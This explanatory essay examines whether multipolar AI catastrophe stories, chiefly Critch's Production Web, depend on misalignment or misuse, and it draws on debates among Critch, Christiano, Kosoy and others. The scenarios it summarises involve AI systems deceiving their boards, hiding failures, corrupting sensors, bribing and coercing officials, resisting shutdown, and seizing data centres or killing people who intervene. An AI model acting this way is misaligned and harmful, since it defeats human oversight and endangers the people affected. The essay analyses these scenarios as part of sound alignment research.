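# Do multipolar AI failure stories depend on misalignment or misuse?

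## What are multipolar failure stories, and what is the objection to them?

A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many AI-equipped actors cause through their interactions, without any one of them controlling the outcome. The actors can be companies, states, or AI systems working for either. In a unipolar scenario, by contrast, a single AI-equipped power dominates everyone else. No multipolar failure has happened at the scale that worries people, so writers mostly argue through stories. In a typical story, nobody wants a disaster, but competition or mutual fear leads them to cause one.

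Some researchers doubt that these stories describe a separate danger. They argue that each story, read closely, contains either an AI that does something its owners don't want or people who choose to cause harm, and that both dangers were already familiar. Much practical planning depends on whether they are right. If they are, making each AI system do what its owners want and keeping AI away from malicious people would solve most of the problem. If they are wrong, the world could do both and still suffer a catastrophe.

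### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most people in the field sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically. The clearest cases were malicious, such as faking video for political disruption or turning a drone into a flying bomb. Accidents meant harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these categories missed a great deal because each draws attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who abused the tool or the machine that went wrong.

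Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which means that a state hit by a nuclear attack still has enough weapons left to retaliate. Submarines, missiles and command systems provide this capability only while the enemy cannot track and destroy them. AI might make them trackable by greatly improving the collection and processing of data. A state that fears for its arsenal then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses the means to respond, even if its motives are purely defensive. A war could start this way without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the scenario to show that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war with every system working as designed and nobody obviously misusing anything, though they did not claim to know how plausible the scenario is.

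So Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third way of looking at risk, which they called structural. It concerns the incentives and relations between actors, which put pressure even on competent and well-meaning people. Changing one malicious person's motives or access helps prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer helps prevent an accident. In a structural case, however, changing any one agent leaves the risk roughly where it was. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope got so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

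Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

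More recent taxonomies usually keep a category for structural risks, and "misalignment" now covers much of what "accident" used to cover. An AI is misaligned when it pursues something that its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, does not want. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks by who is primarily responsible: humans for misuse, AI systems for misalignment, and no single actor for "systemic" risks. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes finer distinctions. It separates misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where the AI does not know that harm will follow. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing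 one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This is the same test as in the avalanche comparison. Shah and colleagues then set structural risks aside, on the ground that the remedy often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

Other researchers still argue mainly in terms of two dangers, misalignment and misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) treat catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence as a tradeoff between the two, since an AI that reliably does what its users want is also more useful to users with terrible aims.

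Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and leave gaps, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a review of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which fit no single category. The most determined attempt at full coverage is *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which uses a decision tree to sort societal-scale harms into six types. The first question is whether some unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If there is none, the harm counts as "diffusion of responsibility", whatever anyone intended. The paper's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many different companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before humans stepped in and reversed the damage. The classification depends on the order of the questions. The objection is roughly that if intentions came first, at every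 step and for every actor, there might be nothing left to put under diffusion of responsibility.

### The Production Web

The most debated multipolar story is the Production Web. Critch (2021) tells several versions of it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The first goes as follows.

Researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly and handle the parts of the job that call for tact. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives. Firms that decline to automate their decisions fall behind.

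The most automated firms also strike deals the fastest, and they begin to trade heavily with each other. Materials, construction, real estate and utilities companies join with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can now operate without any input from outside the group, and this closed loop is the "production web" of the title. One member develops an engineering version of the software that can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, at most of these companies, software and robots have replaced the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

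Oversight lags behind these changes. Human-run banks can't keep up with the companies' transactions, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail that ordinary money left. Courts do little to restrain the companies because antitrust policy in the story is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Board members grow worried and cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone. Resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

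The companies' objectives in the story are a little unclear. In 2021 Critch described each company's objective as, loosely, maximising production in its sector, but added that the true objectives were huge, opaque networks of parameters left over from the early days of the software boom. In Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling, the companies pursue some mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. In both versions, people eventually realise that the companies' objectives are "misaligned" with human survival, a word that critics of the story would easily notice.

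The 2023 version also includes a short analysis of what went wrong. The technology spread while it benefited its users. Control then passed gradually from people to AI systems, because institutions competed to work faster internally and automated companies did better by dealing with other automated companies. People could not agree on when to slow down, or by how much. Once the automated companies dealt only with one another, they had no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Nothing in this analysis involves malice or a malfunction in any particular machine.

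### What a RAAP is

Critch told the Production Web story more than once, and meant it as an example of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which reaches the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. An everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different points without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to separate that friend from the group. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one particular AI system or company may not stop the process, and could even be harder than changing the conditions that all of them face.

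The retellings change the actors and the order of events. In one, coding assistants arrive first and engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the booming companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. A much faster version replaces companies with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency and begin covering the Earth with factories early in the second year. In every version, automation only increases and human control only shrinks, until no humans are left. The cause is always competitive pressure to produce, which Critch calls a control loop, meaning a feedback that keeps pulling the world back onto the same path. A firm that holds back loses business to one that does not, so cautious firms make up less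 and less of the economy, whatever their owners prefer.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, emphasizes that an agent-agnostic process is explained more by roles and market structure than by the conduct of particular firms. Market structure here includes whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, consider a RAAP essentially the same idea as the avalanche.

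The restaurant comparison is imperfect because everyone in the group wants to eat, whereas nobody in the Production Web wants the outcome it reaches. Competitive pressure alone has to produce that outcome. One admiring commenter on Critch's post thought this pressure might not be strong enough. The stories assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but real corporations can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes revolt.

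Critch accepts that the story can also be told agent by agent, with many agents together destroying humanity, each playing a significant part and none being chiefly to blame. Critch regards the two descriptions as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. One is to give every agent a strong enough preference against human extinction, and the other is to reduce competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, while people who press the objection think the first would be almost enough by itself.

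### The objection

The objection takes the form of a dilemma, which runs like this:

1. At each harmful step in a multipolar story, an AI either served its principal or did not.
2. If it did not, the step is a case of misalignment.
3. If it did, the principal wanted the harm or accepted it, and the step is a case of misuse.
4. So misalignment and misuse between them account for every harmful step, and nothing is left over for structure.

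Suppose an automated manufacturer in the Production Web pumps an aquifer dry, and the people living above it have no other water. If the company's board would have been horrified, then the software running the company did not do what the board wanted, which is an ordinary alignment failure in a busy market. If the board knew and let it happen because the quarter's output mattered more, then some people used a powerful tool to do something terrible to others. The same two explanations apply to every other company in the story, so on this view adding more companies never adds a new kind of cause.

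Much of the dilemma's appeal comes from its first premise, which looks like a plain either-or. David Krueger's 2023 post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, attacks the two-category scheme and likens the large majority of existential risk from AI to climate change, in that its sources are structural. Rob Bensinger defended a similar either-or in a comment on the post. He replied that the underlying distinction is perfectly natural: when an AI does something sufficiently bad, its developers either intended that or did not. He added that if a would-be dictator fails to align the AI, the result counts as an accident, because it makes no difference what such a person hoped to do with it. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a related objection to stories in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them.

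### Three versions

People who make this objection can mean claims of quite different strength, and evidence against one of them may leave another standing.

The logical version of the objection holds that every multipolar catastrophe involves misalignment or misuse by definition. A single coherent counterexample would refute it, however far-fetched. Its defenders can always answer a counterexample by broadening their definitions of "misalignment" and "misuse" to cover it, but the broader the definitions, the less informative the claim becomes.

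The causal version uses "misalignment" and "misuse" in roughly their ordinary senses and makes the empirical claim that catastrophe would not happen without one of them. Someone who holds it can admit that philosophers might construct an exception. To refute it, a believer in structural risk needs a coherent and plausible story in which faithful AI systems and people who mean no harm would continue to the point of disaster without anybody stopping.

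On the practical version, solving single-single alignment and preventing misuse would remove most of the risk. Single-single alignment means getting one AI to reliably try to do what its one principal wants. Such an AI can be called loyal, whatever it does to third parties. Because the practical version is only about most of the risk, it can survive several plausible counterexamples if they make up a small share of the danger. It is also the version that bears most directly on where researchers should spend their time. But if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, then success at alignment makes preventing misuse harder. Preventing misuse is also a very large job if misuse includes every harm that an ordinary company accepts to keep up with its rivals. Stopping those harms would take regulation and agreements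 between competitors, which people worried about structure were already asking for. A broad notion of misuse therefore supports the logical version but weakens the practical one.

### The premise in dispute

Proponents of structural risk mostly accept the second premise, that an AI that works against its principal is misaligned. They dispute the third, which says that if the AI served its principal, somebody misused it. Clarke and Whittlestone, for example, write that in some stories about AI systems gradually gaining control of the future, competent actors without any ill intent hand over more and more control because that is the only way to stay economically and militarily competitive. They conclude that such risks can play out with neither malice nor incompetence. The usual definitions of misuse support them, at least in their wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves the term for people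 who intentionally deploy AI to cause harm, and Shah and colleagues reserve it for users who intentionally instruct an AI to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. A board that automates its accounts department because its competitors have done so fits neither definition.

A related complaint is that the phrase "at each harmful step" assumes that some individual steps are harmful, when perhaps only their combined effect is. Any one company's decision to automate might be harmless, or even good for everyone, if the others did not do the same.

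In the discussion under Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes gave the example of two countries at war, each with a powerful AI. The generals on both sides want their AI to win, even if that means killing people in the enemy country and some bystanders. Both AIs do as the generals wish, and their combined actions kill every human. Byrnes counted this as neither an accident nor misuse. A critic will answer that generals who approve mass killing have already accepted a great deal of harm, and that accepting it is bad enough to count as misuse. In the same thread, Krueger asked Bensinger whether intending an outcome means seeking it or merely knowing that it will probably follow. Krueger's own position was that a known side effect is not an accident. Krueger was criticizing people who let AI developers off too lightly, but a defender of the dilemma can use the same point, since a harm that is no accident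 starts to look like somebody's choice.

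## Where in the automated-economy story does an AI stop serving its owners?

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the failures in the Production Web story seemed to happen because the AI systems were misaligned in the usual sense, a problem that applies equally to a world with only one powerful AI. Neither the management assistants nor the automated organisations in the faster version served the goals of the people who used and owned them.

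Kosoy acknowledged that a world of many AIs has problems of its own. AIs loyal to different people might get in each other's way and leave everyone worse off, as fishing fleets do when they empty a shared sea, and better design might prevent this. A loyal AI might also have to compete with disloyal ones already in use, so it would need to be nearly as capable. But Kosoy did not think Critch's scenarios drew attention to either problem.

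Critch replied by asking whether Kosoy was inferring misalignment from the bad outcome or from particular decisions that particular systems made. Critch requested one decision that showed an AI to be badly out of line with its user or creator, and offered to explain how a well-aligned AI could have made the same one. The request was fair, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that any one participant was disloyal, and assuming that it does rules out structural risk in advance. One way to test the story, then, is to go through each decision and ask whether a loyal AI would have made it too.

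### Christiano's questions

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, also thought the story strongly suggested misalignment. He admitted that it contains so few concrete decisions that it is hard to say which are misaligned, so he mostly asked questions.

Christiano first questioned the companies' supposed goal of "maximizing production", asking why a company loyal to its shareholders would have even roughly that goal. He agreed that competition makes firms produce and reinvest a lot, but a loyal firm would do that too. It would automate fully, join the network of trades and run about as efficiently as anyone else. Competition rewards a firm for what it produces, whatever its reasons, so a firm that wants to enrich its owners can make just as many robots as one that wants robots for their own sake. Competitive pressure therefore doesn't explain why loyal firms would stop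 serving their owners. Christiano could think of two explanations. Someone who wanted production as a means might have handed the work to an AI that wanted it as an end, which is a failure of single-single alignment. Or a new collective agent, with goals that no member had, might have emerged across the network, but Critch hadn't described one or explained how it would arise.

Christiano next asked how a firm could lose control of its resources so completely that it could no longer distribute them to its shareholders. If a robot maker in the web doubled its output every year for a decade, its shareholders should become extremely rich and easily able to pay for food and clean water, yet in the story they die with everyone else. Human traders also produce a great deal, and the most productive ones gain influence, but most of what they make eventually turns into things that people want. He asked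 why this would be different if loyal AIs did the trading.

Critch answered that an automated economy might not be so different, because human economies are already on a slippery slope. Many people feel that employers and institutions use them in ways that have little to do with their values. Christiano thought this was an important complaint about who benefits from the economy, but that it didn't show firms failing their shareholders. Another commenter questioned whether firms aim to benefit shareholders even now, since they aim to raise the value of the shares, and a company can do that while poisoning the town where its shareholders live. This distinction matters for what counts as serving an owner, but it doesn't explain how the story reaches its ending, because shareholders can normally sell some of their valuable shares to pay for things they need, such as clean water.

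Christiano asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't discuss the situation openly with its worried board. He argued that even if every firm were trapped in a pattern none of them liked, a loyal AI should be happy to explain the problem and ask for human help, because it too would see the coming outcome as catastrophic. He allowed that the AIs and the people might both fail to see the danger. In that case, somebody would have to describe it before anyone could judge how likely it was.

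He found the ending the hardest part to explain. While farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, the companies go on building factories and supplying them with electricity. If loyal AIs ran those companies and food was desperately short, they would presumably put the same effort into food, and Christiano asked for a concrete account of how that effort fails. Perhaps loyal chief executives had at some point delegated to disloyal ones, in which case he agreed with Kosoy. Or perhaps they wanted to benefit people but would fall behind if they did, and so accepted smaller and smaller benefits. He then wanted to know what they were actually giving up. A firm can accumulate resources as fast as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide how to use them. (How much competition could eat into the shareholders' part depends partly on savings rates, which Christiano and Critch went on to argue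 about.)

### Decisions in Critch's own text

The story itself contains some evidence for Kosoy's charge. Christiano read Critch's line about "large and opaque networks of parameters" as a direct statement that the firms are misaligned. Critch would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned". Since Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, this was a smaller concession for him than it would have been for someone who thinks an AI is either aligned or not. Even so, it means the machines in the Production Web story were never perfectly aligned.

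The late stages are stronger evidence against the AIs' loyalty to their owners than the line about parameters. The people who find that they can no longer stop the companies presumably include the companies' own boards, and a company that keeps running after its board wants it to stop has failed a basic test of loyalty. In the version where banks keep pace by automating, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, and officials find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. A loyal company might fight such a war if its owners wanted to keep it going, but it would have no reason to if they were among those asking for the shutdown.

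The fastest version also includes the kind of individual decisions Critch asked for. Its automated organisations exist to broker business deals for a cut of the profits. One of them sets up anonymous news sites and hides that software runs them. Some of these sites leak true information about companies in ways that make the companies more willing to deal. Homeowners receive free cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. When one organisation negotiates a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, lethal drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them to comply. After that, factories spread until they cover the Earth.

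An unscrupulous developer might have ordered the leaks and the bribes, and that would be misuse. But Critch doesn't mention anyone ordering them, and it is hard to imagine a developer wanting the factories to spread until they killed everybody, including developers. So Critch's challenge can be met using his own text. A defender could reply that this version was only meant to show how fast the process might run, and that a more careful version would leave these details out. That is reasonable, but the defender would then have to explain what happens instead.

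### The board that stops checking

In Critch's best attempt at a more careful telling, the automated chief executive starts out highly aligned with the company's board, though not perfectly. The board gives its views at regular "alignment check-ins", which keep the AI closer to what the board wants. But the board comes to see that these meetings make the company slow and uncompetitive, so it tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. The board, on the principle that done is better than perfect, tells it to go ahead anyway.

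Boards at rival companies are doing the same thing, and each wishes the others would stop. Neither the boards nor their AIs manage to make a deal to all slow down. Critch gives antitrust law as one reason, since it limits what competitors may agree to. The result is a bargaining failure, in which the actors end up with an outcome they all consider worse than another they could have agreed on. Critch had thought this was the obvious way to read the original post, and he later wished he had used the term "bargaining failure" more often in it.

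The repair answers several of Christiano's questions. The automated chief executive doesn't meet with the board because the board has cancelled the meetings. Food and oxygen run short because the companies bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as producing more, but not over objectives that are hard to specify or that interfere with production, such as ensuring that humans continue to exist. Each board approves small losses of control over its own company, while regretting that other boards do the same.

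This version is also much more believable than the original. The AI follows a clear instruction and gives an honest warning, and the board members mean no harm and have understandable reasons for what they do. Critch concluded that one more researcher would do more good by working on how AI-equipped companies and countries bargain than by making alignment cheaper. He granted that cheaper alignment would make the boards' bad trade less tempting. But he argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want, while nobody has a comparable reason to fix the bargaining.

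Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI that keeps its board locally happy while drifting further from what the board really wants to be a paradigm case of misalignment. It is what he would expect if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing machine learning systems in charge. He compared the AI to someone who takes your belongings, won't return them when you ask, and can be restrained only by daily checks so frequent that they can't get any work done. The problem with such a person is disloyalty, not a lack of supervision. Christiano agreed that a loyal AI might be bad at bargaining, but he said the AIs in the story know they could do something else that would be much better for their principals and don't care. He thought a more obvious remedy than a bargain between companies was for each AI to start benefiting its own shareholders.

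Cancelled check-ins can explain a long series of regrettable decisions by a loyal AI, but they can't by themselves explain extinction. Suppose a board stops holding monthly meetings with a human chief executive whom it trusts. She will probably make some decisions that the board would have made differently. She might close a plant that the directors were fond of, or enter a market that they dislike. But she won't spend the company's money on using up their drinking water. Meetings keep a loyal agent informed about the finer points of what the board wants, and she already knows that the directors want to stay alive. If an AI becomes lethal when the check-ins stop, then the check-ins were restraining it, and it was already misaligned.

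One commenter offered a less dramatic reading that is more favorable to Critch, suggesting that the dispute depends on how much work a check-in takes. The AI starts out only slightly misaligned if a single team can do the check-in in a couple of days, but it is a central case of misalignment if the check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training it. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems grow more capable, whereas Critch expects them to stay fairly easy until competition is so intense that even a couple of days is too long a delay. On Critch's assumption, people could live for a long time with slightly flawed AIs, so long as laws and institutions kept competition mild enough for them to go on checking. Reducing competition might then be an easier way to prevent disaster than fixing the flaws.

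That assumption is somewhat at odds with the rest of Critch's position. He expects companies to invest heavily in alignment because it is profitable, yet in his story trillion-dollar companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail, and their shareholders lose everything. Christiano called this the main mystery of the story, and explained it by arguing that the commercial incentive is weaker than it looks. For many purposes, people will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that appears to do a good job and passes the best audits humans can carry out, so companies may stop well short of the alignment that safety requires. If he is right, the boards in the story cancel the check-ins without knowing that their systems only appear to be aligned.

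Later in the exchange, Critch shifted his focus from the individual AI to the network. He proposed that the network as a whole is misaligned with human culture, while each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep operating. In his account, the parts that handle production become so good at cooperating with one another that they overwhelm the human institutions they belong to. Christiano asked for an example and tried to construct one himself, with widget makers in the United States and China. An American firm that gave its manufacturing insights away to Chinese firms would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would weed out the generous firm. Charging would also be better for the United States. He saw no reason why the two widget industries should cooperate with each other any better than the two countries do.

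Critch replied that very fast negotiators could find deals that benefit both sides, such as two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less. No doubt they could, but when two loyal companies both gain from a deal, their owners gain too. For such deals to hurt the owners, Critch has to add that the fastest and simplest parts of a company are also the least aligned, and that they gradually take it over. The story then depends on misalignment again, within the company itself.

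### The same events told as alignment failures

Christiano had already described something close to the Production Web in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), but he explained it differently. He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, while goals that are harder to measure fall behind. For example, it is easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether the candidate deserves the vote, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. People therefore give AI systems measurable proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies diverge from it.

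Corporations in this story first profit from products that people value and later from manipulation, extortion and theft. Investors "own" shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have succeeded. Police forces learn to make people feel secure by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Some countries slow down and quickly fall behind, economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of this matches the Production Web, including the pressure on countries not to stop. But Christiano presented his story as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, another name for single-single alignment.

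Christiano published a longer version, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a week after Critch's post, and called the two similar in many ways. "Outer" means that the systems pursue what their training rewarded, but the reward was a poor match for what people wanted. In the story, automated systems run factories, construction and investment, and eventually humans can't evaluate the plans and have to judge by results. Early on, some of the systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report a strong quarter with no revenue behind it. People respond by penalising any trick they later discover, adding more cameras and auditing the auditors.

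For a while this works, and life gets better by every measure people have. But the systems have learned to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong. In the end they corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Christiano deliberately made alignment somewhat harder and society somewhat more competent than he expected, so he did not offer the story as a forecast.

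Critch asked Christiano, much as he had asked Kosoy, which machines in the story were misaligned and why. Christiano answered that the fraudulent systems go ahead even though they know customers will be unhappy when they find out in a few months. The watchdog systems frighten or comfort people, depending on what people asked for, whereas an honest system would explain the risks as well as it could. The machines that build the sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses in them. In each case the system does something that it can easily tell its operators don't want. Christiano added that the story has no machine that is trying to help people but is hindered by its interactions with other machines. He still worries about this kind of training. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported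 his warning that AI systems are learning to game the grading that is supposed to make them helpful.

Christiano's stories explain the part that Critch leaves blank. In his stories, investors lose control of their wealth because their advisers are deceiving them, and the warnings never come because the systems have learned to prevent bad news. His stories are also invented, so they don't prove that the Production Web would really happen his way. Christiano didn't extend the point to every multipolar story. He thought that intent alignment would be enough to avoid the existential risk in the Production Web, but that AI progress creates or worsens many such risks besides intent misalignment.

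### Which steps survive

Most of the first half of Critch's story needs no misalignment. Software that serves its owners could take over management and trade just as quickly. Regulators could still lose track of the companies, because each company's AI works for the company, and single-single alignment doesn't require it to make auditing easy. Christiano accepted the automation and the trading network without argument.

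The trouble starts when the companies' boards become confused. For this to lead to extinction, the companies' AIs have to keep their own principals from understanding the situation, then from using their wealth, and eventually from switching the machines off. Critch's cancelled check-ins make the confusion more plausible, but they don't explain the later steps, because letting an AI act without asking first doesn't permit it to hide the results or ignore an order to stop.

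Some of the ending might still happen in a world of loyal AIs. The AIs wouldn't be working for people who own no shares, so companies could serve their owners perfectly while using up the water that everyone else drinks. That would be a terrible outcome, but it would have human winners, and Critch's story has none. Oxygen is harder to divide up because owners breathe the same air as everyone else, but each company might calculate that its own restraint wouldn't save the oxygen supply. Kosoy had acknowledged this kind of shared-resource problem at the outset. Loyal AIs could see it coming, however, and both Kosoy and Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought that such AIs would make cooperation much easier. Kosoy thought people could delegate the design of that cooperation to the AIs, and Shulman thought the AIs would warn the governments of the great powers.

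For the Production Web as Critch wrote it, the causal version of the objection looks right. Without the misalignment, the story stops well before extinction. Only the check-in scene is debatable, because the verdict there depends on how much an AI has to do to count as loyal. An AI that obeys an order to hurry, and is honest about the downsides of hurrying, has done everything its board asked.

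## What must "aligned" mean for the objection to work?

Whether that obedient AI was aligned depends on what the word means. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay on the history of the term, researchers coined it for the hard technical problem of building an AI that shares a person's aims so closely that the person can safely delegate to it. This definition requires the AI both to share someone's aims and to be safe to rely on. If safety is part of the meaning, no aligned AI can take part in a catastrophe, and the objection is true by definition, whatever happens in the Production Web. The objection fails almost as easily if an AI only has to please its owner to count as aligned.

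People in the debate have used at least five standards, which run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| An AI is aligned if it... | Do the Production Web's AIs pass? | The objection is then... |
|---|---|---|
| keeps its principal satisfied for now | Yes, until nobody can stop them | false |
| does what its developer wants and approves | Early on, but not at the end | substantive |
| serves its principal's considered interests | Not at the end | substantive if the AI only has to try, nearly true by definition if it has to succeed |
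| serves an institution's interests | Yes, if the company's interest is growth; no, if it is the shareholders' welfare | false on the first reading, substantive on the second |
| carries out what humanity would want on reflection | No | true by definition |

### From pleasing a board to serving humanity

Critch's automated chief executive meets the first standard by keeping its board satisfied with each decision. The other companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also meet it until nobody can stop them, and no one intends harm, so the objection is false by this standard. But Christiano had called an AI like that a paradigm case of misalignment, and believers in structural risk gain little by refuting the objection this way.

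Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, suggested a tougher standard in a reply to Tom Davidson. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. Davidson had argued that the convincing versions of this story either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. Kulveit denied both, using what he considered a fairly common meaning of "aligned", in which the AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that the stories do need misalignment if an aligned AI has to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

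Davidson disagreed. If AIs met even the weaker standard, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AIs that seek power. He was less sure about an AI that resolved conflicts badly and hid the fact, but he thought the concern would be comparatively small if it did the job about as well as a fairly competent human. Another commenter pointed out that AIs that well behaved wouldn't seek power either, which makes the comparison a little odd. Davidson may have meant that disempowerment by well-behaved AIs worries him less than power-seeking does in the world as it is. That would be a good reason to work on power-seeking first, but it wouldn't show that a world of well-behaved AIs is safe.

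At this level, the two sides disagree about facts as well as the definition of "aligned". No developer wants software that uses up the drinking water, so the late-stage AIs in the Production Web fail Kulveit's standard. The objection is right about that story, but only because of the story's details, and it could still be wrong about gradual disempowerment.

The third standard is close to Christiano's own. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) and an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he required only that an AI try to do what its principal wants. By "wants" he meant an idealisation that is hard to define, and he acknowledged that defining it is part of the problem. "Trying" refers to the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys you apples because it believes you like them is aligned even if you prefer oranges. An aligned AI can also miss a harmful side effect,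 or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Under Christiano's definition, then, a loyal AI could still cause a catastrophe by an honest mistake, which the dilemma overlooks because it is neither misalignment nor misuse. To rule this out, a defender of the objection has to add that AIs capable of running an economy wouldn't make mistakes that large. That is a claim about the AIs' competence, and their loyalty doesn't establish it. It is plausible for the Production Web, where the water and farmland run out gradually and visibly, but less obvious for a fast-moving crisis.

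Replacing "trying" with "succeeding" in the definition would remove the gap but leave the objection with little content. No one's considered interests include extinction, so every extinction would show that the AIs involved had failed somebody. In one forum discussion of Christiano's definition, a participant distinguished four possible meanings: the AI intends to do what the human wants, it actually does what the human wants, it intends to pursue the human's true goals, or it actually achieves them. Someone who shifts from the first meaning to the last can make the objection look both informative and impossible to refute.

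Requiring an AI to serve an institution mostly changes its principal, rather than setting a higher standard for alignment. The Production Web's AIs serve their companies very well if a company's interest is to grow, since the companies keep expanding while their shareholders die, but disastrously if its interest is the shareholders' welfare. One critic of the gradual disempowerment argument accepted that it would be dangerous to align every AI to the mission of some organisation, but expected people to be too savvy to give up control like that. In effect, this critic assumed that the principals are human beings, which the dilemma needs to specify but usually doesn't.

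The most demanding standard, alignment with what humanity would want on reflection, easily makes the objection true. Humanity on reflection would not choose its own extinction, so an AI that knowingly helps to bring it about is misaligned, whatever its owner ordered. But nearly everything is misaligned by this standard. One defender of the gradual disempowerment argument remarked that relying on misalignment is an extremely weak condition, because today's systems aren't aligned anyway. The standard is also useless for the practical version of the objection, because an AI with single-single alignment might fall far short of carrying out humanity's considered wishes.

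### Alignment as a matter of degree

The dilemma's first premise says that an AI either served its principal or did not. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a scalar, a quantity that can be higher or lower, because he expects researchers to find ways of increasing it and not ways of guaranteeing perfection. He considers it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as though it were exactly 1. If you multiply 1 by itself a million times you still have 1, but the same operation on 0.9999 gives a very different answer:

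0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

That is roughly 10 to the power of minus 43, which for practical purposes is zero.

One natural way to read the example is that each decision has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, and the result is the chance that a million decisions in a row are all acceptable. Multiplying the chances like this is only correct if the decisions are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. Decisions by copies of the same software probably aren't. At the opposite extreme, a single hidden flaw might spoil either all of the decisions or none of them, and the chance of a perfect run would then still be 0.9999. (This is not entirely comforting, since in the remaining cases everything fails at once.)

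The example also matters only if a single bad decision is fatal. If the decisions were independent, about 100 in every million would be bad, and a company could tolerate that if somebody noticed and corrected them. Critch mentions a related possibility, that systems aligned well enough might converge on perfect alignment by themselves. He doubts that this would happen from a wide range of starting points, or that anyone can define the range without considering the other people whose interests are at stake.

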